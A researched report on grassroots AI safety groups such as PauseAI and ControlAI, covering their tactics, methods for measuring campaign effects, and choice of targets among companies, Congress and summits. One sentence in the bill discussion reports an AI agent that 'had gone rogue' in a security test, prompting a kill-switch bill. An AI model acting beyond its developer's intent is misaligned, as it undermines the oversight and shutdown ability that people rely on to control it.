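# The tactics of grassroots AI safety groups and how well they work

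## The groups, their aims and the tools they use

Grassroots AI safety groups campaign for governments to slow, pause or tightly regulate frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems), and rely mostly on unpaid supporters to apply pressure. They mainly fear that companies will build superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes people at nearly everything, before anyone knows how to control it, and that this could lead to human extinction. PauseAI, one of the first such groups, began in 2023 as a Discord server, and only a handful of people came to its first protest that May.

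The demands vary in strength. PauseAI asks for a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, ultimately under a binding international treaty. ControlAI wants an international prohibition on superintelligence. Others would begin with liability for harm or domestic safety rules and keep an international agreement as the long-term goal. Campaigners don't always expect to get what they ask for. PauseAI US, a separate American organization, writes that most of the good it does will probably come from moving the Overton window, the range of positions a politician can safely hold, so that milder safety laws become easier to pass.

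The groups' demands rest on an explanation of why governments have done so little. Da Rui and Fournes give the fullest version in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, an appeal for funds from mid-2026. They imagine a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on AI risk and more or less believes it, but does nothing, because acting would use up political capital and her constituents write to her about other things. Grassroots work is meant to change what she hears from them. They also cite a real member, Saskia Bricmont, who agreed with PauseAI at a conference in Brussels in February 2026 but asked for more public support. One remark to friendly hosts is thin evidence, and a politician can tell campaigners to find more supporters without promising to do anything herself.

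Public opinion alone doesn't seem to fill the gap. Wiblin (2026) says in *Feel powerless about AI risk* that large majorities in the US, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue is not yet extremely important to them. On this view, the issue lacks salience, which is how much it matters to people compared with other issues, whichever side they take.

### The main groups

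PauseAI is a federation of national chapters that run their own campaigns. A small paid central team maintains the common message, coordinates international campaigns and can revoke a chapter's right to the name. By mid-2026, da Rui and Fournes counted more than fifteen national groups and about two hundred volunteer applications a month. PauseAI had spent under $600,000 since 2023 and had enough money to last until October 2026. They estimated that it needed at least $300,000 a year to keep running.

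Those two hundred applications show interest more than strength, since newcomers were arriving faster than the federation could take them in. The French chapter, the first to support itself, has more than a hundred paying members. That figure is probably a better guide to how many committed members the group can have in a country where it is doing well.

PauseAI US shares PauseAI's name and demand but has its own leadership and approach. By October 2026 it had founded over fifty local groups in 25 states. It also reported 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 5,000 calls and emails. Even if the local groups had done all of this, they would have averaged about four meetings and a hundred calls and emails each since the organization began.

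ControlAI is a borderline case of a grassroots group. It started as a think tank, and its paid staff brief politicians. In Britain, about three full-time advisors collected 125 parliamentary signatures on a statement about extinction risk in sixteen months, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Members of the public take part by using ready-made tools to contact officials. ControlAI reported that by June 2026 people had sent over 195,000 messages to US officials with its help, nearly forty times the PauseAI US figure. A year earlier, it had barely begun building a way to take in volunteers, as two PauseAI organizers, Ben and Severin, noted in a 2025 overview of groups that people could join. A large volume of messages evidently doesn't require a large volunteer organization. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, ControlAI leaders Miotti,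 Amadori and Alfour estimate that a concrete chance of an international ban would cost about $50 million a year, more than eighty times what PauseAI had spent in total.

Humans in Control is the newest of the American groups and the most openly focused on elections. Vael Gates founded it in January 2026, and in August Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, took over as director. Paid staff recruit volunteer leaders, who recruit their own teams, focusing on states that vote early in the 2028 presidential primaries. Its near-term aim is for whoever wins the presidency to take meaningful executive action on AI in early 2029. The group talks about child safety, scams and jobs as well as loss of control over AI, and tries to appeal to both parties. Its organizers say it is too early to tell whether volunteers will stay and build teams that can run without close staff direction.

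Encode is an organization of high school and college students that works on all kinds of AI risk. According to Ben and Severin, its main achievement was co-sponsoring SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

StopAI and Stop the AI Race focus on protest. Stop the AI Race organizes marches to AI companies' offices. StopAI goes further and uses civil disobedience, which means breaking rules deliberately and openly. One of its co-founders, Guido Reichstadter, held a thirty-day hunger strike aimed at the AI companies, living on vitamins and electrolytes. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) reports that journalists covered the strike but Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not respond.

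Some allies are mainly concerned with harm that AI is doing now. The British group Pull the Plug worries about industries, communities and the environment. It wants the government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI (juries of ordinary people informed by experts) and carry out their decisions. The group says on its *About Us* page that it is neither against technology nor anti-AI. In February 2026, it organized a march in London with PauseAI that drew about 300 people.

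The division between the two camps also exists within groups. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, replying to da Rui and Fournes, estimated that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances around AI. This is one organizer's guess, but it suggests that a membership figure may not be a reliable count of people who want a pause.

Da Rui and Fournes sort the field with a scheme from the movement strategist Bill Moyer, who argued that movements stall unless people fill four roles. Citizens treat the concern as normal, change agents organize them, reformers work inside institutions, and rebels force the issue from the margins. They cast PauseAI as the change agent and ControlAI as a reformer. Outsiders tend to take PauseAI for a rebel because it marches; its leaders reply that the marches are there to show how many people care and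 how seriously, and that they will not ally with anyone they expect to foster violence. (They also concede that Moyer's scheme is a practitioner's rule of thumb.)

Nearly every figure above comes from the groups themselves, often from pages that ask for donations. Gates (2026) warns in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, a roundup from late November, that the organizations wrote most of their own entries and that nobody has independently verified the claims. Gates, who founded one of these groups, calls grassroots advocacy arguably the most underfunded area in AI safety.

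### The repertoire

Scholars of protest, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, use the word "repertoire" for the set of tactics that a movement knows how to use and chooses from. Campaigners rarely invent tactics and usually take up ones that they, their audience and the police already recognize. AI safety groups have borrowed nearly all of theirs from older movements. The table lists the main ones. The times in it are approximate, except the one minute for sending an email, which is what PauseAI promises users of its own tool, Activoice.

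| Tactic | Whom it addresses | Effort per volunteer | Response sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, calls and petitions | Lawmakers, through the staffers who read their messages | A minute for a prepared text, longer for a personal one | The office notes the concern; the lawmaker backs a bill |
| Lobby days and meetings | Lawmakers and staffers | Half a day or more, plus preparation | A commitment to a specific request |
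| Testimony and public comments | Committees and agencies | Hours of writing, sometimes travel | A change in the text of a law or rule |
| Leaflets, stalls and talks | Passers-by and local audiences | A few hours | A changed view, or a new volunteer |
| Online campaigns | Followers, strangers, journalists | Minutes to hours | Shares, sign-ups, coverage |
| Pickets, vigils and marches | Companies, governments, the press | Half a day | Coverage, and a visible show of numbers |
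| Costumes, theatre and projections | Photographers and onlookers | Days for a few people | A picture that travels |
| Blockades and hunger strikes | Companies and the press | Risk of arrest or to health | Attention, or a concession |
| Pressure on companies | Employees, customers, shareholders | From a cancelled subscription to a lost job | A change in company policy |
| Legal complaints and court briefs | Judges, attorneys general | Weeks of skilled work for a few | An investigation or a ruling |

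These tactics support one another. PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, has argued that marches bring in people who later lobby, and that a recognizable name helps volunteers get meetings with politicians. A protest that doesn't change any company's behavior may therefore still help by bringing in recruits, and earlier marches may have helped secure some of the meetings a group counts.

There is little data on which tactics volunteers prefer. None of the groups seems to have published a survey of its members or a count of events by type, and PauseAI had no way to track how many people took part in its campaigns until its first Activoice campaign in 2026. The remaining evidence is testimony from organizers, which suggests that volunteers favor other tactics over protests. Meindertsma has written that protests are the most visible part of PauseAI's work but a small portion of it, and that most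 of its results came from volunteers quietly lobbying. He spent far more time writing to and meeting politicians and journalists than protesting. However, he gave no count of those results, and he is not a neutral judge of email, since he built an email tool for volunteers and taught workshops on using it.

The instructions that organizers hand down look much the same. PauseAI UK gives its local groups three core activities:

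- delivering a standard talk on AI risk, over and over, to different audiences
- lobbying local politicians, preferably by bringing as many members as possible to meet their MP in person
- advertising protests and helping people travel to them

PauseAI US likewise divides its work between media, local groups and lobbying. Such lists show what leaders want volunteers to do, which may be quite different from how volunteers spend their time. Laiba Rehman, a student who appears in Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, put her degree on hold to volunteer for PauseAI. She has leafleted, organized media campaigns, given public presentations and helped put on an emergency protest.

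### The surge of attention in September 2026

That emergency protest followed a resignation that none of the groups had planned. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at the AI company Anthropic for four months, announced his resignation on X and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current Anthropic researchers publicly backed him. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the odds of extinction within ten years above 10%.

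Insiders had quit with similar warnings before, but to far smaller audiences. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million in its first two days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

Lichtenberg offers two explanations. One is that a dispute over data centers had already turned the public against the industry. Polls turned against data centers in February and March 2026, and by September at least 71% of Americans opposed having one built nearby. The other is what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep meeting it. A cascade can start from something as arbitrary as which accounts share a post first, and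 it can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The data-center dispute can't be the whole explanation, because Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning and reached about a hundredth of Coxon's audience. Coxon also had serving colleagues who vouched for him within days, which may have helped a good deal. Views measure how far a post spread, not how many people came away thinking AI more important than rent or health care.

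The effect in Washington was quick but limited, at least at first. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action within days. Senator Bernie Sanders said that he and Representative Greg Casar would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, roughly what PauseAI and ControlAI had been asking for. The Republican leadership showed no sign of urgency, and the House had four working days left before the November election. Some Democrats were also unmoved. One senior committee member told Solender that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility, a criticism that would also apply to groups whose volunteers open with the risk of extinction.

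All this makes it harder to judge what the groups achieved afterwards. They had spent three years trying to draw attention to AI risk, and then a single post drew more in a week than any march had. None of the groups seems to have published sign-up figures for the weeks that followed, so even the effect on recruitment is unknown. Some people also acted without any group's visible help. On September 10 a person who gave only the name Courtney, horrified by the news from Anthropic, started a petition on the messaging service Resistbot that urged senators to co-sponsor Sanders's ban. The petition, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!*, collected at least 645 signatures. A senator's office that received those messages could easily have mistaken them for an organized campaign. A lawmaker who came out for a pause that October had probably heard about Coxon, and perhaps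 from voters angry about a data center, whether or not a volunteer from one of the groups had called.

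## How the effect of a tactic can be measured

A volunteer's email or call affects a lawmaker's decision only if several things happen. The lawmaker's office has to notice the message, and a staffer has to record it. That record, usually together with many others, has to change what the lawmaker believes or what she expects to gain or lose by acting. She then has to do something she would not otherwise have done. Any of these steps can fail, and the volunteer usually can't see when one does.

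A co-founder of PauseAI Australia, replying to da Rui and Fournes, described a first meeting at which a politician's staffer said that no constituent had ever raised AI with the office. The co-founder found this implausible because polls showed that four-fifths of the public worried about AI's downsides. Perhaps nobody had written, or perhaps the office had kept no record of those who had, but the politician would have known equally little either way.

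Evaluators sort a campaign's measurable results by how far along this chain they fall. Outputs are the group's own activity, such as emails sent. Intermediate outcomes are responses that fall short of a decision, such as a meeting or a public statement. Final outcomes are decisions, such as a vote or a change in a company's conduct. ControlAI (2026) reported 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers, which is an output. About 30,000 people sent them, roughly five each, so the message count overstates the number of concerned constituents. It also reported support from more than 110 British lawmakers and two debates in the House of Lords, which are intermediate outcomes. ControlAI wrote that it had proven that directly engaging democratic institutions works. It had shown that briefings can win signatures, but no law had yet followed.

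An evaluation of ControlAI that lgonza co-wrote for Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that collaborates with ControlAI, sets out five steps (cold outreach, briefing, sign-up, public statement, parliamentary action) and warns that many campaigns stall between the later ones. It also estimates that over 10,000 emails from British subscribers directly produced five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

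The effect of a tactic is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, known as the counterfactual. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same office, which either got the emails or didn't, so every method of measurement is a way to find a believable substitute for the outcome that wasn't observed.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The usual sources of evidence that a tactic caused an effect are, roughly from strongest to weakest, field experiments, natural experiments, survey experiments, surveys of staffers, case studies and groups' own reports. A source's rank is a poor guide to which steps from tactic to final decision it covers. Some of the weaker sources provide the only evidence about final decisions.

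In a field experiment, researchers use a real tactic on randomly chosen people or offices and compare them with the rest. Because the choice is random, the two groups should be alike in everything else, including their exposure to the news. 50CAN's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023) recommends such trials to campaigners for this reason, but concedes that they answer specific tactical questions and won't settle every debate.

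Trials sometimes find no effect. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments with working lobbyists, which found no evidence that the lobbyists' expertise moved legislators' positions. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) pooled 49 field experiments and estimated that the average effect on voters' choices was zero. A campaign could not have learned this by counting its doorstep conversations. But a trial tests one version of a tactic in one place, usually over a short time, so it can't easily test a movement that takes years to build.

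Researchers can't make protests happen at random, so they look for natural experiments, in which something outside anyone's control affects where protests happen or how large they are. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used rain to study the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that held more than 500 rallies on April 15, 2009. A conservative district is likely to have both a large rally and conservative votes, so comparing large rallies with small ones would not isolate the rallies' effect. Rain, however, keeps people at home without changing their politics. The researchers therefore compared places where it rained with places that had been just as likely to get rain but stayed dry, and attributed later differences in voting to the rallies. As a check, they repeated the analysis using rain on other dates, when there was no rally, and none of those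 dates produced an effect as large.

Not every rain study passes this check. *Do Protests Work?* (Dickens, 2025) reviews five natural experiments and sets aside one on the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, because rain about a month before the protests predicted votes nearly as well as rain during them. (Dickens has donated to PauseAI US and says he would prefer to find that protests work.) All five studies concerned large, nationwide American protests. *Is Demonstrating against the Far Right Worth It?* (Lagios, Méon and Tojerow, 2022) applies the rain method to France, but the method still needs many protests in many places. It could not isolate the effect of the London march of February 2026, which drew about 300 people in one city, compared with at least 440,000 across the Tea Party rallies.

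Another kind of natural experiment compares people surveyed just before an event with people surveyed just after it. *Protest and Incumbent Support* (Yeandle and Doyle, 2025) uses a survey that was under way in Ghana when an anti-government demonstration took place. People interviewed just after the demonstration trusted the president more. This design can detect a backlash that organizers would miss, but it measures only opinion, and only close to the event.

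Survey experiments show randomly chosen people different messages or news stories and ask what they think. They are cheap and work well for comparing wordings. However, everyone in the experiment has to look at the message, whereas most people walk past a leaflet. An opinion given to a researcher also may not lead to any action. Even this sort of evidence is scarce on AI. Social Change Lab's *How to Mobilize People on AI Risk*, a funding proposal for message tests, argues that incomplete findings would still be more than the field has now.

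Surveys of staffers cover what happens to messages once they reach a lawmaker's office, which experiments on the public do not measure. Staffers know which messages get logged and which reach the lawmaker. They are less reliable on what changes the lawmaker's mind, because they may not know and because they have reason to say that their office listens to constituents.

Case studies reconstruct how a particular decision was made, and they can trace a tactic's effects all the way to that decision. Their weakness is that the order of events proves little about cause. Google DeepMind gave British government testers early access to a new model a couple of months after PauseAI UK's open letter criticized it for not doing so, but the company may have had other reasons. Comparing countries can help. The ControlAI evaluation argues that the campaign must have been the main cause of British lawmakers'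 statements on extinction, since lawmakers elsewhere had made no similar statements. This is reasonable, but PauseAI UK itself believes that British politicians were already more aware of AI risk than those in comparable countries, which would explain some of the difference.

Comparing many campaigns doesn't necessarily show how well a tactic works either. In a later review of AI advocacy, Dickens cites a 2009 book on lobbying which found that most factors did not predict who won. He recommends talking to policymakers partly because of his own calculation, which he describes as very rough.

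### How many offices a trial needs

Suppose that 10% of congressional offices would take some step anyway, such as co-sponsoring a bill, and that a tactic raises this to 20%. That would be a very good tactic. A group wants to test it by contacting half of the offices in a trial, chosen at random, and leaving the other half (the other "arm") alone. The standard approximation for the number of offices needed in each arm is:

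n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share that would act anyway and p₂ the share that acts with the tactic. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, which means accepting a 5% chance of seeing an effect when there is none. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The square brackets hold the variation to expect from chance. With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.20:

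n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01 = 196

The trial therefore needs about 390 of the 535 voting offices in Congress. About 20 offices in one arm would take the step and about 39 in the other, so the finding would depend on a difference of about 20 offices. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, the number of offices needed rises quickly as the effect gets smaller, and soon exceeds the number in Congress.

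| Share that acts, without and with the tactic | Offices per arm | Offices in all |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 59 | about 120 |
| 10% and 20% | 196 | about 390 |
| 10% and 15% | 682 | about 1,360 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,834 | about 7,670 |

A volunteer group that could manage only 50 offices in each arm would detect the doubling from 10% to 20% less than a third of the time. At that size, a difference must reach about 14 percentage points to count as significant. That is more than the true difference of 10 points, so any significant increase the group found would exaggerate the effect. A nonsignificant result would be equally uninformative.

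Real trials are harder than the formula suggests. A trial of constituent pressure needs volunteers who live in nearly two hundred randomly chosen districts and states. Lawmakers and their staff also talk to one another, so a lawmaker who signs on to a bill because of the calls may persuade a colleague in the control group, which hides part of the effect.

A tactic's early effects are much easier to measure than its later ones. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a field experiment with the climate group Extinction Rebellion UK that reached over 350,000 Facebook users. A group can learn a good deal from such a trial about which advertisement brings people to an event, but not about whether the event changed a vote.

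### Four traps

Without a comparison group, campaigners have to interpret events as they come, and four mistakes are easy to make.

It is hard to credit one group with an outcome because several groups usually press on the same decision at once. After an attempt to block state AI laws failed in 2025, PauseAI US called the defeat "a tale of grassroots victory" in a newsletter title preserved in Reletter's *PauseAI US* archive. Its volunteers may well have helped, but many others also opposed the attempt. When a similar bill appeared in 2026, more than 130 organizations signed one letter against it, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). Failures are just as hard to attribute. Six groups, including Encode, backed a petition urging Representative Lori Trahan not to co-sponsor such a ban, and over 3,800 people signed, as MacKenzie reported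 in *Voters Warn Trahan*. By June 2026 she was one of the bill's two named sponsors. The petition might still have softened her position, but no one could say which group deserved the credit.

News can drive both activism and policy. PauseAI built a rapid-response system to alert volunteers to major events, and by mid-2026 had used it once, when Anthropic released its Mythos model. The tactic is sensible, but it makes volunteers busiest when lawmakers are already hearing about AI from others. A researcher who compared the weeks before and after such an event would attribute the effect of the news to the volunteers. The weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation pose the same problem.

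Campaigners also tend to meet lawmakers who already agree with them. ControlAI's evaluators report that 48.5% of politicians signed after a briefing, not counting those who already supported the campaign. Excluding prior supporters removes the most obvious error, but politicians choose whether to accept a meeting, and those who accept are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the invitation. Some might have signed if asked by email instead. The figure therefore can't be used to predict how many would sign if ControlAI briefed everyone.

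Finally, groups report their own successes. PauseAI UK listed a film screening in Parliament among its achievements but didn't say how many lawmakers came. A commenter remembered hearing that it was one or two. The same commenter questioned the group's claim that attendance at its protests doubled about every seven months, because half of the London marchers had come with Pull the Plug.

Published research can have a similar problem if studies that find no effect go unpublished. A commenter on *Protest movements*, a forum post about how effective protests are, noted that a thousand studies of a useless tactic would yield about fifty significant results at the 5% level. If only those fifty were published, the tactic would look very effective. Dickens tested how much missing studies could distort his own findings by pairing each result with a hypothetical unpublished study that found no effect.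 The estimated gain in vote share per protester fell by almost half and was no longer statistically significant.

### What the groups record

The groups mostly count outputs. PauseAI's public log for its Australian chapter lists 70 emails to policymakers and 70 petition signatures for February 2026, but does not record how many policymakers replied. An email tool gave PauseAI its first participation figures, but the French chapter's total for a later campaign was still an estimate, of more than 1,000 emails.

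An older PauseAI roadmap lists a system for tracking outreach among its completed tasks, but da Rui and Fournes wrote in mid-2026 that the organization was still setting up a professional one to log contacts and responses. Some chapters have started their own tracking. The German chapter tracks its local groups against a set of performance indicators. Australian volunteers share sample emails and compare the replies they get, though one of them says the chapter is still working out how to track the effect of different actions.

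Counting replies is better than counting emails sent. But to estimate what would have happened without the emails, volunteers would also have to record what happened at offices they didn't contact, preferably chosen at random.

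## Choosing whom to press: companies, legislatures, summits or the public

AI safety groups have pressed AI companies, legislatures, international summits and the general public. Which target makes sense depends on whether it can grant the demand, what it loses by refusing, and whether ordinary people can reach it.

Companies can act fastest because executives can hold back a model or let outsiders test it without waiting for a vote, so a narrow request has some chance. Google DeepMind's early access for British testers, which followed PauseAI UK's open letter, may be an example. A pause is a far larger request. Executives expect their rivals to carry on if they stop alone, in which case they would lose their position without making anybody much safer. Da Rui and Fournes agree that pausing alone is no long-term answer. They also cite a public statement by Anthropic that the world would benefit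 from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. A company gives up little by endorsing an option for everyone. It also loses little by refusing to stop, unless campaigners can win over its employees, customers or shareholders.

A legislature can remove companies' fear of domestic rivals, because one law binds every company in the country. Wiblin argues that the US government could stop the race to superintelligence with little difficulty if that were really its top priority, because only a few thousand experts have the know-how, and the machines come from a handful of factories and sit in enormous buildings at known locations. Lawmakers can also lose their seats, and in his view they particularly fear blame for a disaster that someone had warned them about. Volunteers can reach lawmakers because nearly every voter has a representative who wants to keep their vote.

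Passing federal legislation is slow. A major bill normally needs committee approval, a majority in the House, the votes of 60 of the 100 senators and the president's signature. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill to oversee frontier developers, seven weeks after a discussion draft appeared. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, approvingly described this as fast for Congress on any subject. But introducing a bill is easier than passing one. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

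Summits bring rival governments together, which matters because a pause in one country doesn't stop the others. But they seldom produce binding commitments. At Bletchley Park in 2023, the US and China both signed a declaration that warned of catastrophic harm from AI, but neither took on a binding duty. The agenda has since moved away from safety. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, describes a shift in international meetings toward sovereignty, investment and adoption. Delegations lose little by ignoring campaigners, and most volunteers can reach them only through their own government.

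The public is the easiest target to reach and mostly agrees already, but it can't pause AI development itself. People's worry has an effect when they put pressure on governments or companies by voting, working or shopping differently. Da Rui and Fournes argue that politicians can see and count supporters once a group has organized them. If so, a group may gain more by organizing the minority who care a great deal than by persuading a few more people to agree.

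### The India summit and other summit campaigns

PauseAI built its first coordinated international campaign around the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to da Rui and Fournes, twelve chapters took part. Supporters sent thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries, and thousands of people signed petitions.

The summit ended with a voluntary declaration that contained neither a pause nor any binding limit on frontier AI. Nobody seems to have shown that the campaign had a smaller effect, either. If it had, there would probably be evidence, such as a representative raising the emails with a minister and a delegation then asking for different wording. Da Rui and Fournes report no such evidence. They call the campaign a successful test of PauseAI's infrastructure, a more modest claim that is probably fair. PauseAI had no organized presence in Asia at the time, so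 it had no chapter whose members could press the host government as voters.

Summits may be more useful as a source of promises. At the Seoul summit in 2024, Google and other companies made voluntary safety commitments. The following year, PauseAI UK published an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking them, and more than sixty British politicians signed it. Politicians can complain more easily about a specific broken promise than about the general pace of AI.

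The French chapter ran a campaign around the 2026 G7 summit, which France hosted, and packaged it as a kit for other chapters. French volunteers could at least vote in the host country, which makes this summit a better target than the one in New Delhi. But da Rui and Fournes don't report any effect on either summit.

### What American volunteers could ask Congress for

An American volunteer who gets a congressional office's attention needs something definite to ask for. There were at least six candidates in 2026.

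| Bill | Sponsors | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Senators Hawley (Republican) and Blumenthal (Democrat) | Require advanced systems to go through a federal testing program before release | Introduced in September 2025; not law |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Representatives Lieu (Democrat) and Moran (Republican) | Require developers to be able to shut systems down, and let officials order it | Introduced in July 2026; not law |
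| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Senator Sanders (independent) and Representative Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until new rules exist | Unveiled in September 2026; not law |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Trahan (Democrat) | Create a regulator and an evaluation system, without binding federal safety standards | Revised text released; not law |
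| MONITOR Act | Senator Schiff (Democrat) | Require approval before a developer releases an advanced model | Introduced; not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats) and Maloy (Republican) | Place government evaluators inside companies and set binding standards | Discussion draft |

Sanders's bill goes furthest. It would ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

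The AI Kill Switch Act would do much less, since companies could go on building stronger systems as fast as before. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could step in if a model carried out a risky action that its developer hadn't intended. The sponsors announced the bill days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had gone rogue in a security test (Rozen, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, 2026). The bill is probably an easier request to bring to a Republican office, though, because it has a Republican sponsor.

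In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three proposals for a federal regulator and consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. All three would give a new office in the Commerce Department the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Officials could limit how fast a company's capabilities grow and require human oversight, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Among proposals with a Republican sponsor, it comes closest to what a group seeking a slowdown wants. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately.

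Volunteers can check these bills against what their own groups have called the minimum. In September, Encode and Humans in Control signed a letter to Senate leaders calling for binding standards set by government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026). The SAFE AI draft comes close to all of this, while the revised FRONTIER Act lacks the binding standards. The similarity doesn't show that the letter influenced the SAFE AI draft, because many others had been demanding similar things by the time the sponsors released their outline on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

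Bills that this Congress hasn't passed will lapse when it ends on January 3, 2027. An office that agreed in December to co-sponsor the bill would be backing it for only its last few weeks, so a promise to support it in the next Congress would be more useful.

### Did voters' concern reach politicians in the midterms?

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, but AI was not voters' main concern. About four in ten named the economy as the country's most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI doesn't seem to have decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures.

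Voters chose to restrict or ban data centers in 40 of the 41 ballot measures that dealt with them, according to *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). These measures let the public decide directly, without going through a legislature or a company. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in US data center capacity. No AI safety group has come close to slowing the industry that much. But PauseAI can't claim much of the credit for the votes, because some of these voters were objecting to a particular project nearby and the group deliberately keeps its distance from general anti-AI feeling.

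Politicians noticed the anger before anyone voted. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against the tech industry or data centers, according to an analysis that Merchant cites. Potential presidential candidates also rushed to release AI proposals in September. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) found that pro-AI super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, struggled to turn their money into victories. Hashim adds that the industry group Leading the Future lost the only competitive race it entered, while pro-safety groups did well. These results may make lawmakers less afraid of the industry's money. But one competitive race is weak evidence, and in a landslide a group's record depends heavily on which party's candidates it backed.

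AI may also have mattered as part of other complaints. Irwin, Hashim and Ford's *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (2026) suggests that it touched on issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and a sense that government serves the wealthy. That would help explain why AI appeared in so many advertisements even though so few voters ranked it first.

After the election, Trahan (2026) argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters had backed guardrails and that her party couldn't wait until 2028 to deliver them. She had a bill to promote, so her actions are better evidence than her article. In June she was still sponsoring a bill to block state AI laws, but her revised FRONTIER Act leaves stronger state laws in place. Jacob Coxon's warning and the Democratic landslide came in between, and Obernolte, her Republican partner on the original bill, is not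 formally on the new one. Any of these could explain the change, as could the earlier petition against her sponsoring such a bill.

Voters' concern clearly reached politicians, but it may not have been about extinction. Someone angry about a data center has no particular reason to want limits on automated AI research. The election gave lawmakers a motive to act on AI, but the more ambitious ideas in the December bills probably came from advocates, experts and insiders who had been warning about frontier systems.

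### Whether middle powers are worth pressing

Middle powers such as the UK, which have some international influence but aren't superpowers, can't stop an American company from training a model in Texas. *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026) suggests that Donald Trump may be the only person whose agreement is both necessary and sufficient for a freeze on frontier development. Even a founding director of PauseAI Australia, replying to da Rui and Fournes, accepted that achievements in Australia would do less to solve the problem than the same achievements in the US.

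PauseAI UK has sketched a scenario in which a million people march after an AI disaster and the prime minister opens talks on a global pause. A commenter roughly estimated its chances at 0.5% by multiplying three guesses: 50% that protests keep doubling in size, 10% that a big enough disaster happens, and 10% that the government acts. Accounting for how little leverage Britain might have over other countries would lower the estimate further. The guesses are very uncertain and cover only one route, and British pressure could also help in less dramatic ways.

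One such way is to convene other governments. Da Rui and Fournes argue that a treaty needs a government with enough standing to call the meeting, as the UK did at Bletchley Park, and enough other governments with political reasons to attend. Wiblin suggests that a middle power could go further and declare AI companies' use of AI to improve AI a national emergency. Doing so might make it easier for other governments to prioritize the issue, but no country has tested this.

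The UK also has some direct leverage, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters there and OpenAI and Anthropic have large offices. The European Union already has a law covering general-purpose models. At PauseAI's Brussels conference, Brando Benifei, who helped steer that law through the European Parliament, suggested extending its code of practice to restrict development beyond certain capability thresholds. Such a restriction would affect American companies that want to sell in Europe.

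Governments don't always need popular pressure to agree on limits. Da Rui and Fournes concede that earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, came about without a strong political constituency. They think AI is different because companies and governments have much more to gain from continuing to develop it.

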